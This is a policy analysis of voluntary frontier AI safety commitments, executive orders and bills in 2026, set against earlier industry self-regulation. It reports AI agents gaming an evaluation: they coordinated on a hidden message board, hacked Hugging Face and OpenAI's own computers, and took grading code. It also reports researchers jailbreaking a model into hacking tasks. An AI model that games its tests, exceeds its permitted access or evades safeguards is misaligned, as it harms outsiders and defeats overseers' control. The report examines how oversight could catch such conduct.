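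Vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. The 2023 signatories said they would publish safety reports for significant new releases. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report about three weeks later. Google described the first release as experimental, so its defenders could argue that the promise did not yet apply.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more definite commitment to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon met the deadline, while xAI published a draft. It probably helped that a missing document is easy to notice. But each company chose its own thresholds, and it was harder to monitor whether signatories kept their promises to assess their models' risks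 and be open about how they did so. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, had published no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2 when the US center tested the model in 2026.

### The accord of September 2026

By September 2026 the AI industry had a public image problem much like the chemical industry's in 1989. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

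On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

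The accord has four steps. Companies will adopt "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Staff inside each company will monitor those controls, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as a separate step. An "independent external auditor" will assess whether the controls work, and a board committee will evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

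Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Trump expected the accord to work because the companies' futures were at stake and they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Chemical Manufacturers Association had relied on much the same pressure.

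### What has happened since

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, chairs the force, and he and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord.

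Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". One of them, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents early. On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

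The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed.

| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | December 2026 |
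| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also have little to audit at first, since the companies do not need minimum standards until a month later. The companies will set those standards themselves, like the targets under Responsible Care, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets a weak standard.

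Professional auditors have complained about the lack of rules for their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Both work for firms that sell audits and could gain from stricter entry requirements. Still, the problem they describe would also let a lenient certifier drive out a strict one under Ball's plan.

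### Turning a promise into an obligation

A voluntary promise can become legally enforceable when somebody relies on it, most simply through a contract. A hospital that buys an AI system can make the supplier promise annual safety audits, and can sue or cancel if the audits don't happen. But the contract protects only the customer. If someone uses the same model to attack a different hospital, that hospital has no contract to enforce.

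American securities law also lets shareholders sue over false statements in a prospectus, the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. A company that falsely told investors an outside auditor was checking its models would be taking a serious legal risk. But disclosing a danger gives a company some protection. According to Duball, Anthropic's prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of possible real-world consequences from errors or misalignment in its models. Shareholder lawsuits compensate investors for their losses but do not compensate people harmed by a model.

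The broadest way to enforce voluntary commitments is the law against deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has often used this law against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises it had made voluntarily, and Facebook agreed to a settlement that legally bound it for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that settlement.

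The FTC is investigating AI companies under its existing powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and could lead it to change how it designs its models.

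The inquiry began before the accord, so it must have started with the companies' earlier conduct. But it could make the accord more effective. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force, so the companies are making their promises to an official who can subpoena them. His two roles could also make the accord less effective if a company on good terms with the task force came to expect lenient treatment from the FTC.

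Deception law has the side effect of encouraging vague promises, because specific claims, such as "An independent auditor reviewed our controls this year", are easier to prove false. Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the companies as saying they "will aim to have" a board committee meet by 31 January, which would be very hard to prove false. Wang and colleagues want companies to make precise commitments that outsiders can verify, but a company's lawyers may well advise the opposite. The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair rather than deceptive, without having to show that a company broke a promise.

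### When companies comply

| Standard | Who checked | Cost of ignoring it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | The company itself | Pressure from other members | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Grid standards before 2005 | Mainly the industry | Pressure from other companies | FirstEnergy broke several before the 2003 blackout |
| Nuclear operators' institute | The institute, with a regulator behind it | Possible shutdown | Much lower risk of accidents |
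| UL certification | UL, in its laboratory and at the factory | Lost sales and dearer insurance | Very wide adoption |
| 2023 AI commitments | Nobody | Bad publicity | Evidence for 53% of indicators on average |

Companies complied best with voluntary safety standards when an outsider checked their work and a bad result cost them money, and worst when they set their own targets and graded themselves. Judging by the public evidence on AI, they also kept cheap and visible promises more often than expensive or hidden ones.

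Insurers and buyers can impose the penalty instead of a government, and UL relied mainly on them. But the harm from faulty wiring falls mostly on the people who buy it or their insurers. Blackouts, nuclear accidents and hacking with AI harm many people who had no say in the precautions, as in the earlier example of a firm that skips a safety test. The nuclear institute had a regulator behind it from the start, and the grid's standards got one after the voluntary system failed.

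Only six companies have to keep the accord, which makes it easier to notice if one falls behind. They will probably hire their auditors on time, because that is cheap and the public will know if they don't. Delaying a profitable model because an auditor found its controls too weak would cost a company far more, and the accord does not yet require this.

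## Can light-touch governance deal with security threats?

The September accord is a form of light-touch governance, which relies on voluntary measures and existing law and adds few binding rules. Like the Clinton administration's 1997 internet policy, it lets companies lead. The Trump administration had already tried this approach on a security problem in June 2026, when it issued Executive Order 14409 on AI models that are unusually good at hacking.

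### The case for a light touch

AI's harms are hard to predict. The European Union had to rework its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents apparently broke into another company to find out how their own test was scored, which a legislator in 2024 would hardly have thought to ban. This unpredictability is a good reason to avoid detailed rules, but not to avoid inspection, because inspectors are most useful when nobody knows what will go wrong.

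Rules also tend to favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. Some of the best evidence comes from the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that within a week the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which made the supplier market 17 per cent more concentrated. A rule that applied only to the few developers of frontier models would do less to concentrate the market, since none of them is small.

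Delaying releases for testing could help foreign rivals. The US center found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as an American model released four months earlier. If that is the size of the American lead, a 90-day delay would use up three-quarters of it and a 30-day delay a quarter. The actual loss would be smaller, because a developer can keep training its next model while officials test the current one. But officials might also fall behind on testing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites three recent months in which developers released six models.

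Rules made too early can lock in bad practice. In 2003 a NIST guideline advised people to mix different kinds of characters in their passwords and change them regularly. Many organisations made this compulsory, and their staff chose predictable passwords and changed one digit at a time. NIST dropped the advice in 2017. The guideline was voluntary for most of the organisations that followed it, so standards can do this harm too, though a law would probably have been harder to undo.

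Finally, officials could abuse the power to delay a release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say.

### The case for doing more

Security is a hard case for voluntary measures because an attack can spread before a standards committee or a court can respond, as WannaCry did in May 2017. The software locked people's files and demanded payment. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries, by Europol's count. It disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, which had to cancel thousands of appointments.

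The victims were also outsiders, so those who could have prevented the attack had too little reason to pay for prevention, like the firm that skips a safety test. Some of the relevant knowledge was secret. WannaCry used a technique that, by most accounts, the NSA developed and thieves then stole. Officials who know which attacks work cannot share everything they know with an open committee.

That last point is a reason to involve intelligence agencies, but also a reason for caution. The NSA had reportedly kept the flaw for its own use for years instead of telling Microsoft. An agency that both attacks and defends computers has mixed motives, as the back door in NIST's random number generator had already suggested.

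### How an administration opposed to regulation came to review models

President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day back in office. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic says the model found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By early May officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

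The president's supporters disagreed about what to do. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted an order, and that Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's allies asked for mandatory testing. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, relayed the industry's fear that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement.

The White House invited company leaders to a signing on 21 May and called it off about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He signed a revised order privately on 2 June.

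The signed order differs little from the abandoned draft, which Gizmodo obtained. Both are voluntary and disclaim any power to license models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable differences. The signed order cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had wanted 14, and it added the commerce secretary to the chain of consultation, above the director of NIST.

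The law firm Jones Walker takes the shortening as a sign that officials saw the window as a burden on competitiveness rather than a safeguard. That may be too harsh, since the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in a week. Thirty days may be enough for such tests, though not for a careful study of how much a model helps novices.

Sacks's fear that voluntary standards could become mandatory has a precedent. The Federation of American Scientists describes how officials built NIST's voluntary cybersecurity framework into the annual audits of federal agencies in 2016, without any new law.

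### What the order sets up

Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the NSA's director decides that it crosses the threshold on the classified hacking benchmark. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will count, and the public cannot comment on the criteria.

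A participating developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model after the government's review. The partners might include a bank or power company, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems. The public may get the model later than the partners.

The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can share the software flaws they find, check them and decide which to fix first. The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. It coordinates repairs but cannot order a company to make one, and the administration had not said which agency would run it from day to day (SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026)).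 Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. The Treasury, which leads the work, had not specifically asked Congress to fund it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

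Section 3 of the order ends by stating that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute anyway. In Jones Walker's view, the result looks like oversight but includes no power to reject a model.

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* did not expect the order to change much, because most big developers had already agreed to let the US center test their models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considered it more important, because a mandatory system would also need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities.

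### Ten days later

Amazon researchers reportedly got around the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, and made it perform hacking tasks it should have refused. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a restricted model called Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

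Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic said other available models could do the same things, and that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. A White House official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use.

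On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wider release on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says much the same.

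The shutdown did not literally contradict the order, though the Center for American Progress also calls it a stark contradiction. The disclaimer means only that Section 3 creates no licensing power, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws, which are the source of export controls. But a company deciding whether to refuse a request will care more about what happened to Anthropic than about that distinction.

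These events are a problem for supporters of a light touch, because the government intervened in the industry even without new rules. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned on 26 May that without an orderly process, a White House under pressure would improvise and overreach. The order was meant to create that process, but its framework was not due until August.

### A framework that few people can read

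Officials finished the framework on 31 July and kept it secret. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30 days, developers would have to store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

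Companies that were not invited to the White House briefing did not know what the framework contained (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for it to be published (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026).

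Testers have good reason to hide the questions in a hacking test, because developers could train their models on them and attackers could learn from them. The case for secrecy is weaker for rules on who must be consulted or how a company can challenge a decision. Supporters of a light touch warn that compliance favours large firms, but a voluntary scheme whose rules only large firms can read would favour them too.

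### Seven hundred agents and one target

While officials were finishing the framework, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

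The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so safeguards that refuse requests from malicious users would not have been triggered. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also built on the work of others on 19 July to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

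The order's review would probably not have helped even if it had been running. It measures whether a model can hack, which OpenAI's evaluation was already doing, but the danger came from what the agents did with that ability. It also starts when a model is nearly ready for release, and this attack happened during testing. The framework's security rules, as Axios describes them, control who can access the model and do not address the problem in July, which was what the model itself could access.

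| | Prevent | Detect | Contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Written standard** | Rules for isolating agents | Monitoring and logs | A shutdown plan |
| **Voluntary review under the order** | Unlikely | Unlikely | Gold Eagle could warn others about the flaws |
| **Body with inspection powers** | Tests of the isolation before work starts | Compulsory logs and incident reports | Orders to stop and keep evidence |

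OpenAI already meant to isolate its agents, but it lacked a reliable check that the isolation worked. A standard could have covered the right subjects, as the October guidance on control incidents did three months too late, but an auditor who read only OpenAI's written procedures might have found nothing wrong.

An inspector could have demanded a demonstration, such as having a specialist try to pass messages between the agents before the evaluation began. Of the options in the table, this offers the best chance of prevention, though it is far from certain to work. No inspector could watch every experiment at a large developer, and the UK institute's own tests let models take unsanctioned actions against outsiders. Detection within hours would still have depended on OpenAI's monitoring.

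Legal powers would have helped most after the attack. METR cannot compel a company to answer, so its investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary reports from AI companies "insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim. Supporters of a light touch can fairly cite the suit as a way to use existing law, without a new regulator, to make a company pay for harm to outsiders. But it came four months after the attack, so it can only deter future ones. If the case depends on whether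 OpenAI took reasonable care, the lack of an accepted standard in July may help the company. The October guidance would make the same defence harder in future cases.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers it controlled, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A voluntary standard does not bind a developer in Beijing, and the US center can test the developer's open-weight models but cannot keep them off the internet. An American inspector would have no right to enter the developer's offices either.

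The White House framework exempts all open models, including American ones (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). According to Axios, it also states that nothing in it should restrict these models after release. The exemption is partly reasonable, because restricting American open models would not remove Chinese ones and might push customers towards them. But it also leaves the government with no agreed process for examining an American open model before release, the last point at which anyone could hold it back. A developer could even avoid the review by publishing the model's weights.

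Foreign open models weaken the case for strict rules at home, because attackers can use whatever is available, but they do not eliminate it. If open models are about four months behind in hacking, as GLM-5.2 was, holding back the best American models gives defenders time, and the benefit depends on how they use it. Trusted partners can use a model like Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems before a comparable open model appears. Patching those flaws protects them whichever model an attacker later uses, so Gold Eagle and the early access scheme could reduce the danger from models that the rest of the order cannot affect.

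### Where security costs something and where it pays

Security measures involve some real trade-offs. During a month of review, a developer loses a month of sales and everyone outside the trusted group goes without a useful defensive tool. Open weights help small companies and researchers but give attackers the same model. Storing details of unreleased models on government computers creates a target for spies, as the Congressional Research Service warns. Inspection powers also have a drawback. The Atlantic Council would let the US center's findings trigger restrictions, but warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can be used against them.

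In other cases security and adoption support each other. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that large companies and infrastructure operators may hesitate to use new models if they cannot tell whether the models pose serious risks to them. A hospital will more readily give an agent access to its records if independent testers have already tried to hijack the agent. Clear emergency rules would also help. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials publish their criteria for restricting a model, put their evidence in writing, and let each emergency order expire after 30 days unless they renew it with new evidence. Under such rules the government could still have shut down Fable 5, but Anthropic's customers would have known why and roughly for how long.

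## How do laws and bills divide the work between standards and government?

Members of Congress proposed several frontier AI bills in 2026, none of which has become law. One would put rules for emergency shutdowns into statute. Most would let developers or standards bodies define a safe model, while the government would license auditors and fine companies that break the rules. California, New York and the European Union have already passed laws on frontier AI, and all three also rely heavily on documents written outside government.

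### Where the parties agree, and where they stop

Technical standards appeal to Republicans as a way to avoid a new regulator and to Democrats as a first step towards binding safety rules. Both parties also want American standards to spread abroad before Chinese ones do. In 2024 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the US center a legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored another on American leadership in standards. Neither passed, but in June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, included versions of both in a draft called the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

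One part of the draft, which shows what the parties share, would have federal agencies form coalitions with like-minded governments to promote private-sector-led standards. China could not join these coalitions unless the US trade representative certified that it complied with World Trade Organization rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

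The parties want different things from a safety standard. Scott Franklin, a Republican who sponsored a later bill with Obernolte and Trahan, praised the bill for sparing "smaller innovators" from federal red tape (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Trahan's deputy chief of staff said she wants independent experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and a law that makes clear when companies are responsible for what their AI does (Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026)).

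Republicans disagree with Democrats and with each other over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Mandatory testing is also contested, because President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. Democrats disagree among themselves about who should write the requirements. Trahan's bills leave much of that work to companies and auditors, while Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, campaigned for an independent agency with power to police developers.

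### A center that can only ask

The least controversial proposal is the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would write the US center into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would test models with their developers' agreement and support NIST's work on voluntary standards. It would also report on whether companies adopt those standards and what stops those that don't. The bill denies the center's director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" and leaves state law unchanged. The committee approved it unanimously in June.

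The center's budget would be up to $20 million a year, twice its current maximum. Obernolte, who sponsored the bill, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill would let the center hire up to 15 technical experts and pay them as much as the vice president, which is still far less than the $800,000 that Mueller and Yoo report for some new PhDs in industry.

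The bill's two confidentiality clauses matter more than the money. The center could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer. Companies would have less to fear from cooperating, but no regulator in the country could use some of the best evidence about a dangerous model. The bill separately allows the director to publish evaluations, but it does not specify whether a test result counts as information from the developer.

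### Two proposals with fines

The Great American AI Act draft went much further. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire auditors ("independent verification organizations") licensed by the center. The center would get $100 million a year, plus fees. It would keep writing voluntary guidelines but would also regulate the auditors.

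The draft drew opposition within hours. The House Democratic Commission on AI said it "does not meet the enormity" of the problem (McGuireWoods, *The Great American AI Act*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part of the draft on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It has six sponsors, three from each party. The table compares the three proposals.

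| Task | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | Voluntary standards | Developers, in their own frameworks | Developers, above a federal minimum |
| Testing | The US center, if developers agree | Developers; the center also evaluates models | Developers and auditors |
| Auditing | Nobody | Auditors licensed by the center | Independent auditors, with licences for those who assess the largest firms |
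| Penalising | Nobody | Federal and state attorneys general, up to $1 million a day | The same, plus emergency orders |
| Responding to incidents | Shares information | Reports to the center within 15 days | Reports to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| State law | Unchanged | No state rules on developing models for three years | No new state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk |

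OpenAI's blueprint would have the US center test models before release, which neither Obernolte and Trahan's draft nor their bill requires.

The FRONTIER Act gives its powers to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and gives the center no role. The bill does not mention testing staff for the Under Secretary. If Congress passed both this bill and the House Science bill, one part of the Commerce Department would test models and another would regulate them. The confidentiality clause would then stop the regulator from using what developers had told the testers.

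### When is a catastrophic risk acceptable?

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

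The bill sorts companies by size. Each category includes only companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the other figures cover the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly audit |
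| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed auditor |

Franklin's smaller innovators would escape most of this. A laboratory that spent billions on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would too, because its revenue would be too low for it to count as large. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which is a weakness if developers keep finding ways to build dangerous models with less computing power, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested they might.

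In its framework, a large developer would choose its own risk thresholds and describe how it had taken account of widely accepted standards and best practices. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days. A written standard could therefore influence the law through both the companies' frameworks and the federal minimum, even though the bill makes no particular standard compulsory.

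For the very large developers, the licensed auditor must judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage would be $5 billion a year, so the model would pass. At 5 per cent, the expected damage would be $25 billion and the model would fail.

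This test counts harm to outsiders, which a company deciding alone has reason to ignore. But it requires an estimate of the chance of disaster accurate to within a few percentage points, and no agreed method can provide one. It also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. With benefits of $40 billion, the same model would pass even with a 5 per cent chance of disaster. Congress would be leaving the most political decision in AI safety mostly to private auditors, who would judge how much danger the public should accept for a given benefit.

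### What happens if a model fails

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would pick and pay its auditor, as under Ball's plan for private certifiers, but the act deals better with the risk of lenient auditors. Applicants for a licence must submit their test methods and prove their independence from the AI industry. The under secretary must revoke an auditor's licence if models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This revocation rule is close to the payment rule that Bova and colleagues recommend.

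The under secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to check an auditor's findings. But probably fewer than ten companies are big enough to need a licensed auditor, so each auditor would depend on a few clients. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors were staying independent.

The bill would protect licensed auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and only with clear evidence of wilful misconduct. An auditor that approved a dangerous model might lose its licence but, unlike an insurer, would rarely pay for the damage. Developers would get no such protection, so the bill avoids the main problem with Ball's liability shield.

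The bill is weakest in dealing with a bad assessment. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire an auditor, withholding records or breaking its own framework, but not for failing the assessment itself. For a company at the bottom of the top tier, a year of such fines would come to about a tenth of its annual AI spending. The developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do about the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor then says whether that is enough. The under secretary's rules might later require some corrections. Otherwise, the government could act directly on a bad result only if the danger was imminent.

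The bill's powers over imminent danger are much stronger than anything in the September accord. An auditor who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first suspension order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day and, if wilful, lead to up to ten years in prison.

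These powers would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors do not mention Fable 5 in their summary, but the clause fits that case well. Officials could no longer shut down a model on these grounds by using export controls and giving no written explanation. They might still be able to do this by citing a smaller risk, because the restrictions apply only to catastrophic risks. Officials who feared $500 million of damage could therefore face fewer restrictions than officials who feared $2 billion.

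The bill would also have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It covers models that companies use internally and lists "loss of control" among the incidents a developer must report within 72 hours. But under the bill, only an auditor OpenAI had already hired would have had the right to inspect the agents' isolation before the test began.

### After the November elections

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

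Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and at least seven Senate seats changed hands, as Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act to pass within a few months. He thinks it will require testing and approval for the most powerful models and preempt fewer state laws. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party cannot wait until the 2028 election to act.

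On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill after such a defeat, and a policy analyst told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that Democrats could attach AI rules to routine bills that have to pass every year. A serious accident could also change minds. Unless one of these things happens, a federal law requiring testing looks unlikely before 2029.

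Control of Congress still gives Democrats the power to question companies. Committee chairs can call executives to testify under oath, and one prominent House Democrat has already asked for such testimony. In October, several senior House Democrats wrote to five AI companies to ask about security and cases where their models had acted in unintended ways.

### Europe waited for its standards

The European Union connects standards to law more tightly than any American bill would. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The requirements are general. A system must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", for example. A harmonised standard supplies the detail, in four steps:

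1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on a particular requirement.
2. Committees of experts from the member countries draft the text and agree on it.
3. The Commission checks the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities treat its system as meeting the requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not.

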